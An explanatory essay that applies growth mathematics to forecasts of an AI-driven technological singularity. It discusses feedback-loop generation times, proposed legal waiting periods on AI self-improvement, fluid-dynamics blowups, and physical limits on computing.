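The theorem doesn't work in reverse. The nth derivative of the exponential e^(t/4) is e^(t/4)/4ⁿ, so its speed, acceleration and all higher derivatives grow forever. After a century the level is 72 billion, the speed 18 billion and the acceleration 4.5 billion, and at every later date all three are larger but still finite. A singularity requires the derivatives to pass every finite value before a fixed date.

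The physicist Richard Jones makes the same point about Moore's law in the Soft Machines blog post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*. For such a trend to produce a singularity, the percentage rate of improvement would have to keep increasing. He accepts that this rate could increase, and interprets the first industrial revolution as an example. But the rate of change then settled at a higher value, whereas a singularity would require it to keep rising without limit.

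The balance of a savings account that compounds at a fixed rate of interest accelerates, and its acceleration also increases, yet the balance is finite at every date. The common informal argument that progress must reach infinity because it has these two properties therefore fails.

### The growth rate must become infinite too

Applying the theorem to the logarithm of A gives a stricter test. As Ord points out, whenever A exceeds every finite value, so does ln A, and both do so by the same date. The first derivative of ln A is the growth rate of A, so before a singularity the growth rate and all its derivatives must also exceed every finite value. An exponential fails this test because its growth rate is constant.

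Taking the logarithm a second time makes the test stricter again. The derivative of ln(ln A) is the speed of A divided by A ln A, and this ratio must also be unbounded. Under Kurzweil's preferred law, dA/dt = kA ln A, the ratio is always k, which is another way to see why the law has no singularity.

Ord gives an example that looks much more like a runaway. Some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone who knew only the power-law models might conclude that the growth must be hyperbolic. If the pattern continues, however, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t per month, and integrating it gives ln A = 0.05t², so

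A = e^(0.05t²).

The growth rate rises without limit, but only by a constant 10 percentage points a month. The second derivative of ln A is therefore bounded, so there is no singularity. A still grows about 1,300-fold in the first year and about three trillionfold over two years. These figures assume continuous compounding. If A instead grows by exactly 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it rises 310-fold in the first year.

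The reciprocal of the growth rate distinguishes this pattern from a power law with a singularity at time T. Under the power law, the growth rate is 1/((p − 1)(T − t)), so its reciprocal falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T. Growth rates of 10% and 20% in successive months have reciprocals of 10 and 5. On a straight line the next reciprocal would be 0, which would mean infinite growth in the third month. In this pattern, the third month's rate is 30%, so the reciprocal is 3⅓. It then falls to 2½ at 40% and 2 at 50%, by a smaller amount each time.

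*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper places Kurzweil's predictions in Type I. In its models, the outcome can depend on which work machines take over.

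Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, while technology A improves at a constant rate g. If we ignore wear on the machines, output grows at the rate g + sA, where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Because A grows exponentially, this growth rate does too. If g is 2% and sA starts at 3%, the economy grows by 5% a year at first, by 24% after a century and by 166% after two. Every derivative of the growth rate increases forever, but output is finite at every date.

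The result changes if machines also do all the research. Technology, A, then improves at the speed KA^φ, where K is the stock of capital and φ is positive. Aghion, Jones and Jones first show that the growth rates of A and K both rise, but this doesn't prove there is a singularity, because they might rise too slowly. With the constants simplified, the product of the two growth rates is A^φ. A grows faster than K, so its growth rate must exceed A^(φ/2). A therefore improves faster than A^(1 + φ/2), and growth at that speed reaches a singularity in finite time.

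This proof depends on the lower bound, and such bounds are easy to get wrong. Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof for a related model, in which machines do only part of the work, as mistaken, and credits Trammell with a correct one.

### Infinite speed at a finite level

Even derivatives that become infinite by a fixed date don't guarantee an infinite level. Consider

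A = 10 − √(T − t).

A year before T, the level is 9 and the speed is ½. With 0.01 years left, the level is 9.9 and the speed is 5. With a millionth of a year left, about half a minute, the level is 9.999 and the speed is 500. At T, the speed and all the higher derivatives are infinite, but the level is 10. A gains only about 0.01 in the last hour. ProofWiki's *Differentiable Function of Bounded Variation may not have Bounded Derivative* uses the mirror image of this curve, √x, whose slope becomes infinite as x falls to zero while √x stays between 0 and 1.

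Jafari and colleagues call this a gradient singularity. The distinction matters when judging a forecast, because a prediction that progress will become infinitely fast could come true with hardly any further progress.

The level also becomes infinite only if the speed grows quickly enough. If the speed grows as 1/(T − t)^q, the level becomes infinite when q is at least 1 and stays finite when q is smaller, as in the square-root example, where q is ½. At q = 1 the level is −ln(T − t), a growth curve that Ord tabulates and that follows from the law dA/dt = e^A. With time measured in years, this level is still only 38 a nanosecond before T.

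The same feedback law can lead to either result. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* (Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, 2003) models economies in which people who have seen large price rises expect still larger ones, and push prices up accordingly. If r is the rate of inflation, the law is dr/dt = ar^m with m above 1, so r becomes infinite at a finite date. The price also becomes infinite if m is between 1 and 2, but if m is above 2, the price stays finite and only its slope becomes infinite. With m = 3, the logarithm of the price has the square-root shape above. Stronger feedback therefore has a milder effect on the price level, because inflation surges so late that it has little time to raise prices.

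Sornette and colleagues' best-known cases fell in the range where the price itself becomes infinite. For Hungary, they fitted prices from April 1945 to mid-July 1946 and calculated that the price would become infinite on 3 September 1946. The government replaced the currency before then. The researchers expect hyperinflations to end somewhat before the calculated date, since governments and central banks have to act before prices become infinite.

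### Whether one simple law makes all of this easy

By the theorem, infinitely many derivatives must grow without limit before a blow-up, but this does not by itself make a blow-up improbable, because a single feedback law can produce all of that growth. Under the law dA/dt = A², for example, the nth derivative is always n!A^(n+1), so every derivative grows without limit as A does. Aghion, Jones and Jones get unbounded intelligence in finite time from one short equation of this kind. Nobody can multiply a probability for the speed by another for the acceleration and so on, because these are not independent events.

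The theorem also does not give infinitely many separate reasons to doubt a singularity. Over a finite period, a cap on the fourth derivative implies a cap on the third, the second and the first, so it is harder to establish than a cap on the speed, and it is hard to imagine what could limit the fourth derivative of AI capability directly. Anyone who wants to rule out a singularity still has to find a real limit, most plausibly on the level, the speed or the growth rate.

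The better reply is that a forecast of infinity requires its law to hold at every level, however high, while an exponential forecast for a given date requires its law to hold only up to some finite level. The law needn't hold exactly. Ord notes that small constants or random deviations usually don't prevent a singularity, provided that the speed stays positive. But if growth permanently becomes exponential or slower at any level, A never becomes infinite.

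Technological trends can last a long time. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943 that performed about 500,000 operations a second, with a Chinese supercomputer that reached 9 × 10^16 in 2016. Speed rose by about eleven orders of magnitude, doubling roughly every two years on average. Suppose that the law dA/dt = A² held over an equally wide range, starting from A = 1 a year before T. By the end of that range, about 0.3 milliseconds would remain. If dA/dt then stopped rising, A would merely double by T. There would be no singularity, but A would still have risen a hundred-billionfold within a year.

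Richard Jones points to a close parallel in the physics of polymers, which are long, chain-like molecules. The physicist Sam Edwards described them as wiggly at every scale, although a real chain stops being wiggly at the scale of its atoms. This didn't trouble Edwards, who said, "I know there are atoms down there, but I don't care." The theory works very well for anything larger than an atom, but because it ignores the atoms, it also produces infinities that no real molecule has.

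A growth law may fail below some timescale as well as above some level. Under dA/dt = A², a quantity that has reached 10^11 doubles again in about 0.16 milliseconds. The equation permits this because it makes the growth rate at each instant depend on the level at that instant, as if every gain took effect immediately.

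## Timing the feedback loop

Researchers have to design, train and deploy a better AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. The steps in AI research can last months or years, and Ord's 2026 model represents them as separate steps.

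### Progress in rounds

In this model, Aₙ is the level after n trips round the feedback loop, and Tₙ is the *generation time* of the nth trip, meaning how long it takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The level changes only at the end of a round:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Suppose every round takes a year. Only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the level on that date is the starting level plus a finite number of finite gains. That sum is finite however fast f grows, so A has no singularity.

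Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity one year after it equals 1. If A instead increases by A² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years, A has 209 digits but is still finite.

The rounds needn't all be the same length. If no round can take less than an hour, at most 8,766 of them fit into a year, and the same argument applies. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and they must do so quickly. Solomonoff's halving times shrink fast enough, but Moravec's series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does not. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement:

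*A has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound.*

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If the times add up to a finite total S but the gains have no finite total, then for any finite level, some round takes A past it, and that round finishes before time S. A therefore exceeds every finite level before S.

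A curve can steepen because each step gains more or because it takes less time. The equation dA/dt = f(A) doesn't separate these two causes. If progress comes in discrete steps, larger gains alone never produce a singularity, but steps that take less and less time can, even if the gain per step doesn't grow.

### Enormous gains without a singularity, tiny gains with one

Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In one, a loop with enormous gains, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the level, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after two years and one month it has 620 digits. After ten years the loop has completed about 12,000 rounds, and the level is far too large to write out. It is still finite, because the sum of the round times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

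In a loop with tiny gains, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, but their gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite when they end. A grows slowly for nearly all of that time. It has gained about 70 by the halfway point, 461 with one year left, and about 1,050 with one day left. The loop with enormous gains passed that last level before the end of its second year.

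Ord argues that a tiny difference in how fast generation times shrink can outweigh any difference in the gains. The two loops also show how little a forecaster can learn about the next decade from the word "singularity". The loop with tiny gains must complete about 10^200 rounds before its final year begins, and by then each round lasts about 10^−202 years.

### A continuous process with a delay

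Progress need not come in jumps for this argument to work. A company might improve its systems a little every day, while each improvement takes a fixed time d to affect research. The equation is then

dA/dt = f(A(t − d)),

where A(t − d) is the level at a time d earlier. Ord notes that growth under this equation can be super-exponential but can't have a singularity. Solving it one interval of length d at a time shows why.

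Suppose f(A) = ¼A², the delay is one year, and the level is 1 at every date up to the start. During the first year, the speed depends only on levels before the start, so it stays at ¼ and A rises in a straight line to 1.25. During the second year, the speed depends on the first year's levels, which we already have. Integrating gives A = 11/12 + ⅓((t + 3)/4)³, which reaches 1.57 by the end of that year. The second year's levels then determine the third year's speeds, and so on.

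| Years | Level with no delay | Level with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.06 |
| 4 | no finite value | 2.87 |
| 6 | – | 7.5 |
| 8 | – | 47 |
| 10 | – | over 4,000 |

The procedure works for any continuous f. On each interval, the speed depends only on levels of A from the previous interval. Those levels have a finite maximum, so the speed does too, and A grows by only a finite amount. Any date is a finite number of intervals away, so A is finite on that date. A singularity becomes possible again only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

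### Why a falling doubling time isn't enough

The doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much A grows during it. Ord defines a round's doubling time as the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that round. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A in two seconds.

The doubling time can therefore fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Suppose every round takes a year and squares the level, so that A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The four rounds contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1½. The doubling times halve as they do in Solomonoff's series, which would reach infinity after 24 months if it started at 12 months. Here each doubling time lasts a whole year, so the level after 24 months is 16. By the twentieth round,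 the average doubling time is about one minute, although each round still takes a year.

A forecaster arguing for a singularity therefore needs evidence that the loop itself is getting shorter, and a reason to think it can keep shortening without end.

### How long the loops take now

AI research contains several feedback loops of very different lengths. Ord gives rough lengths for some of them. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), adds figures for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

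| Loop | Example of one round | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips | decades |
| Chip design | a better chip for existing factories | Ord gives no figure |
| Pretraining | designing a better training process and running it | months for the design; about 3 months for a leading training run |
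| Post-training | further training of an existing model, for example on problems with checkable answers | Ord gives no figure |
| Software around a model | rewriting the *scaffold*, the program that gives a model tools and instructions | seconds |

The three-month figure dates from March 2025, when the gap between new frontier models was one to two years, and it may be out of date. Without the missing figures, nobody outside a company can tell whether its feedback loops are shortening. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, above all for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers.

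Loops can also get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger amounts of computing power take longer to build and bring into use, so larger projects take longer to yield a product. If a company relies on ever larger projects, its generation time might therefore rise even as AI speeds up the research.

### Whether retraining stops the acceleration

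Davidson concludes that if every new generation of AI needs months of training from scratch, this would slow the acceleration in an AI software explosion but not stop it.

Davidson starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The number is very uncertain and could be as low as two or higher than ten. When retraining is included, doubling the pace of the whole cycle requires AI systems to do the research twice as fast and train their successors in half the time. They can halve the training time by using a twofold gain in training efficiency to train an equally capable model faster, rather than a more capable one in the same time. That takes one extra doubling, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five.

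The feedback exponent p in the power law falls from 1.2 to about 1.17. The time to infinity is proportional to 1/(p − 1), so it rises by 20%, the slowdown Davidson gives. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise have doubled each time software doubled, with retraining it doubles only after two doublings of software, and the time to infinity is twice as long.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which software progress is already about ten times its early-2025 pace when AI takes over the research. In this model, the delays are much longer because training runs haven't had time to shorten in advance.

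| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

These results don't contradict Ord's theorem, because neither of Davidson's models contains a minimum training time. The estimate of six doublings assumes that training time can keep halving, which requires companies to split each run across enough parallel chips. Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. The spreadsheet treats training as continuous. Half of the computing power is used to find better algorithms and the other half to keep training the same system, so a better algorithm immediately makes that training more effective. A fixed minimum delay, however short, would remove the dates at which progress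 becomes infinite from both models, though the early acceleration could look much the same. Davidson does not expect an actual infinity either, and assumes that AI would reach some other limit sooner.

### Four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI systems can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time. If every round multiplies A by the same factor, an explosion would then pass through four phases:

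1. Human researchers set the pace, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially again, now at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

Suppose each round doubles A, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the last. If the rounds could keep shrinking forever, they would add up to ten years, and A would then be infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after 24 rounds and 9.2 years, when A has risen about 17-million-fold. By the ten-year mark A has risen 8.6-billion-fold, and from then on it grows about 4,000-fold a year until it nears its ceiling.

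Before the minimum takes effect, the growth is the same in both cases. A forecaster with perfect data for the first nine years could fit the curve with a singularity exactly and still be wrong about the tenth. Evidence for a minimum has to come from studying which steps in the loop take time and why.

Growth in the third phase depends on how much each round increases A. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. If each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, growth stays super-exponential even then. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible, but does not derive it from data.

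### Overlapping loops and very short minimums

Companies continue their research while a model trains. With enough training runs under way at once, a company could put a slightly better model to work every day, and progress might look smooth enough to describe with an ordinary continuous equation.

Overlapping training runs shorten the interval between models, but not the time an improvement takes to affect research. If each model takes 90 days to train, a model released today still depends on ideas that are at least 90 days old, even if another follows tomorrow. The delay equation with d = 90 days describes this case and has no singularity. Its solution grows smoothly, so smooth growth isn't evidence that the delay has gone.

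Several loops of different lengths can't produce a singularity either, if each takes some time. The shortest delay then sets the length of the intervals in the proof. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a loop through the software around a model may take only seconds.

Ord replies that such fast loops cover only a tiny part of AI research and would probably soon run out of improvements. An agent that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold might make some progress, but it seems very unlikely to take off without changes to the underlying model. For instance, if rewriting can at most double what a given model achieves, any further gain requires a better model, so the slow loop still limits the rate of progress. Ord's argument is plausible but isn't based on measurements. Forethought's note considers fast loops more promising, since large gains from post-training and from running models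 more efficiently could permit very fast progress without retraining from scratch.

Removing the infinity with a very short minimum generation time may hardly change what people experience, but a longer minimum can. Under dA/dt = ¼A², a quantity at level A takes 2/A years to double, and a minimum generation time starts to matter when the doubling time has fallen to about the same length. If A starts at 1, a 90-day minimum matters from a level of about 8, a one-day minimum from about 730, and a one-second minimum only from about 63 million.

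Growth can still be fast when each round of feedback takes a minimum amount of time. With one-day rounds, the same law adds A²/1,460 to the level A each day, which takes A from 730 to over a trillion within a week. A stays finite, but in practice the difference from a singularity would be hard to notice. A minimum of months would matter more, because it would change the forecast while A was still close to its starting level.

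### A wait imposed by law

Regulation could also set a minimum time for each cycle. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company that developed a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

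Applying Ord's theorem to this proposal is an inference, and Amodei's case for the wait does not depend on it. If every improvement had to wait 60 days before it could contribute to the next, at most six rounds could finish in a year, or four with a 90-day wait. A would stay finite while the rule lasted, however large the gain from each round. Training already takes time, which might prevent an infinity even without the wait. The wait would replace an unknown minimum time per round, which AI systems might reduce to days or hours, with a known one.

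The proposal is looser than this calculation assumes, because it covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Smaller improvements might not trigger it, and researchers could keep using older models, including to improve the software around them. These other feedback loops would still have minimum times, but shorter ones.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. Developers would file a fingerprint of each saved version of a covered model with an auditor. They could not use that version internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days had passed, but they could keep training the model in the meantime. Progress could then be almost continuous, but the models doing the research would always be at least that many days old, which is close to what the delay equation describes.

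Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The delay is short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3½ to 5 months. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence because both come from the same group's modelling.

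Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Gould and Bostock calculate that 14 days would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the explosion needs six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

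A fixed wait slows the feedback loop proportionally more when the rest of the loop is short. If no useful research continued during the wait, adding 60 days to a 300-day round would make it 20% longer. If AI had cut the rest of the round to 10 days, the same wait would make the round seven times as long.

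## Finding the physical limit that the equation leaves out

Physical limits, unlike government waiting periods, can't be repealed, but a growth equation may still leave them out. In the equation, A then becomes infinite, which no real quantity can do. In some examples from fluid dynamics, researchers can calculate where the equation stops matching the fluid and how much it gets right before that point.

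### A vortex that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a continuous fluid and ignore its individual molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in finite time under these equations, or whether viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, would always smooth out the motion first.

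OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by one of the company's AI systems in September, that a fluid's speed can become infinite in the equations. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force sets it moving. Its total kinetic energy stays within a fixed bound, but its speed grows without limit as a certain finite time approaches.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inward while stretching along its axis into an ever thinner column. Fluid spins faster as it approaches the axis, like a skater pulling in their arms, and then escapes along the axis, which makes room for more. According to OpenAI's technical paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, if τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the core is proportional to τ^½ and its typical speeds to τ^(−½−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Each time τ falls a hundredfold,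 the core becomes ten times narrower and slightly more than ten times faster. Its volume shrinks almost a thousandfold, so the core holds less and less energy even as it speeds up, and infinite speed doesn't require infinite energy. In the notation of the power law, this is growth with p just under 3.

An infinite force in the equations can easily produce infinite speed, so the hard part was keeping the force smooth. The column alone would need a force that grows without limit around its edge, so the proof adds ripples there that draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry momentum to the places that lack it. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), by two mathematicians at Fudan University, uses the same design.

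Many experts found the force too contrived. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can never work without it. But in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI heavily to prove that a fluid can also blow up with no external force. As the mathematician Terence Tao outlines in a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they numerically computed an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then showed that an exact solution lies close to it. The version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, takes that numerical flow as given. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the pair had not yet released it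 on 21 November.

The unforced case is closer to a growth model because the fluid's own feedback produces the infinity, without an external force designed to cause it. It still requires a very special flow. Under dA/dt = A², A goes to infinity from any positive starting level, but nobody has shown that ordinary stirring does the same to a fluid.

### Which assumption fails first

A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so at some point the equations must stop describing it. OpenAI notes that one would then have to track each particle individually. But in water, another assumption would probably fail before individual molecules mattered.

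The equations in these proofs treat the fluid as incompressible. This is reasonable only while the fluid moves much more slowly than sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. The core's radius when it reaches that speed depends on its *Reynolds number*, which is its speed times its radius divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. For the spinning motion, OpenAI finds that this number rises without limit as the core shrinks. If it has reached 1,000, a core in water spins at the speed of sound when its radius is about 0.7 micrometres, or more than 2,000 water molecules. At that speed the water compresses and radiates sound, and the equations include neither effect.

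The assumption that the fluid is continuous, rather than made of molecules, fails only when the core is about a nanometre across. With a Reynolds number near 1, both assumptions would fail at about the same size. Water at ordinary pressure would depart from the equations even sooner, because pressure falls towards the axis of a vortex. When the flow reaches roughly 10 metres a second, the pressure there is low enough for vapour bubbles to form, as they do around ships' propellers.

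### The neck of a falling drop

A dripping tap produces a singularity that anyone can watch. Before a drop falls, a thin neck of water joins it to the tap. Surface tension squeezes the neck, and the squeezing pressure rises as the neck gets thinner, so the neck shrinks faster and faster. Joseph Keller and Michael Miksis derived the scaling law in 1983. If γ is the surface tension, ρ the density and τ the time left before the drop separates, the radius of the neck is

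r = C(γτ²/ρ)^(1/3),

where C is about 0.7 for a liquid as runny as water. When the neck has a radius of a tenth of a millimetre, about 0.2 milliseconds remain and the radius is shrinking at 0.3 metres a second. At one micrometre, 0.2 microseconds remain and the shrinking is ten times as fast. At τ = 0 the radius is zero, and both the pressure and the speed are infinite.

The law leaves out viscosity, which becomes important in water at a radius of about 14 nanometres, where its effects match those of inertia and surface tension. Below that radius, r shrinks in proportion to τ instead of τ^(2/3). This second law also ends in an infinite pressure, but it leaves out the random motion of individual molecules, which matters as much as surface tension at about a nanometre. In 2000, Michael Moseler and Uzi Landman simulated liquid jets about six nanometres wide, molecule by molecule, and found that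 this motion changed the shape of the neck as it broke.

The two-thirds law can therefore hold from about a millimetre down to some tens of nanometres, a range of between four and five orders of magnitude. High-speed cameras have confirmed it down to micrometres. The drop comes off within a fraction of a microsecond of the time at which the law gives an infinite pressure. The pressure never becomes infinite, but the water separates into two bodies, and a new law has to describe what happens next.

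### How much an infinity reveals

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) treats every singularity in physics as a sign of laws that physicists have not yet found. He gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. By the physics of the time, such an electron would radiate away its energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. At that point, the distance between them would be zero and the attraction infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over several decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

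Hut considers predictions of a technological singularity just as wrong. He is right about the infinity, but a forecaster can't tell from the infinity alone whether the missing term takes effect immediately or after an enormous change. The laws for the collapsing atom and the drop both end in an infinity, yet the atom's law fails at the atom's ordinary size, so the collapse never begins, while the drop's law holds as the neck becomes tens of thousands of times thinner. Moore's law, Hut's main technological example, is also a poor fit because it is exponential and has no singularity.

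Engineers carried on as before after the Navier–Stokes result. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, how the proof affects the field, and the short answer was "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University explained that the equations describe the physics well enough within a certain range, and that their users already knew they were an approximation. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassures readers that planes will not fall out of the sky.

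Engineers know from long experience the range in which their equations for fluids hold. Nobody has that experience with AI doing its own research, so a forecaster has to find the terms missing from the equation and calculate where each one takes effect.

### Energy and heat

Computers need energy, and they turn all of it into heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a minimum for one basic step, the erasure of a bit of information:

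E = k_B T ln 2.

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. Jafari and colleagues use this minimum, together with limits on cooling, memory and bandwidth, to derive a ceiling on improvement from a computing facility's power supply. A facility that draws one gigawatt at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. To get from erased bits to improvement, they must also assume that each unit of improvement takes some minimum number of erasures.

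Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it needn't erase anything as it goes and could in principle use less energy per step. Quantum mechanics still sets a finite limit on how many steps it can take each second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if all of its mass served as energy for computing.

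Energy supply sets a nearer limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The agency expects the total to reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, so it would double in roughly five years. The table shows how many doublings it would take to get from 55 gigawatts to four much larger amounts of power. It also compares growth that doubles every five years with growth on Solomonoff's pattern, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

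| Power that data centres would use | Watts | Doublings | Time with five-year doublings | Length of the last doubling if each takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world now generates | 3.5 × 10^12 | 6 | 30 years | 2 months |
| 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 14 | 70 years | 5 hours |
| All the sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 22 | 110 years | 75 seconds |
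| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 53 | 265 years | 35 nanoseconds |

On Solomonoff's pattern, all 53 doublings fit into ten years. The last 31, which go from the sunlight that strikes the Earth to the Sun's entire output, take less than 75 seconds. Light travels about ten metres in the 35 nanoseconds of the final doubling, but it needs more than four seconds to travel the Sun's diameter. Nobody could build the equipment in that time, and a signal to switch it on could not reach the far side.

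The second row of the table is there because of heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but fusion reactors, or satellites beaming down power, would add extra heat. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Extra heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C, before counting any effects on clouds or ice. An amount equal to all of the absorbed sunlight would warm it by roughly 50°C. Computing on Earth would therefore reach the heat limit several doublings before the limit set by sunlight.

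### The room left in efficiency

Computing can grow without using more energy, because chips can do more operations per joule and better software can do the same task in fewer operations.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the time, which is between seven and eight doublings. They based this on the minimum energy for switching transistors, sending signals along wires and replacing leaked current. Other kinds of hardware might go further. They also estimated that a simple operation on 4-bit numbers used about 15 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit. Even if an operation erased only one bit, efficiency at room temperature could double only 24 times before reaching that minimum.

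Software improvement also has a limit, because every task takes at least one operation. If a task takes 10^26 operations today, better algorithms can halve that number at most 86 times. Nobody expects them to come close to that limit, and for most tasks the real minimum is unknown.

Even with extremely generous allowances (all of the Sun's output, hardware that erases one bit per operation, and software that finishes the task in a single operation), the world's data centres could double how often they do the task only 53 + 24 + 86 = 163 times, a factor of about 10^49. A literal singularity needs infinitely many doublings.

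The total is for a fixed task at room temperature. Colder computers could add some doublings, since Landauer's minimum is a hundred times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero. Reversible computers might add more. Neither would make the total infinite for a given amount of matter and energy, so unlimited growth would require more of both.

### Distance and matter

The next source of power as large as the Sun is another star, and the nearest is more than four light-years away. From that point on, the speed of light governs growth. Anyone who expands in every direction at that speed, written c, will after t years have reached at most the volume

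V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

Because the volume grows with the cube of time, this growth is much slower than exponential. To double the volume, the expansion has to last about 26% longer than it already has. After 100 years the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes 260. The growth rate is 3/t, which falls towards zero. An expanding civilisation might keep growing for a very long time, but exponential growth at any constant rate would eventually exceed its supply of matter and energy.

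Packing more matter into the same space can only postpone the limit, because enough mass within a given radius collapses into a black hole. Any finite region therefore holds a finite amount of usable matter. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies away at an accelerating rate, and most of those that astronomers can see are already too far for anyone leaving now to reach. The total amount of matter that can ever be reached is therefore finite, not just the amount within reach at a given date.

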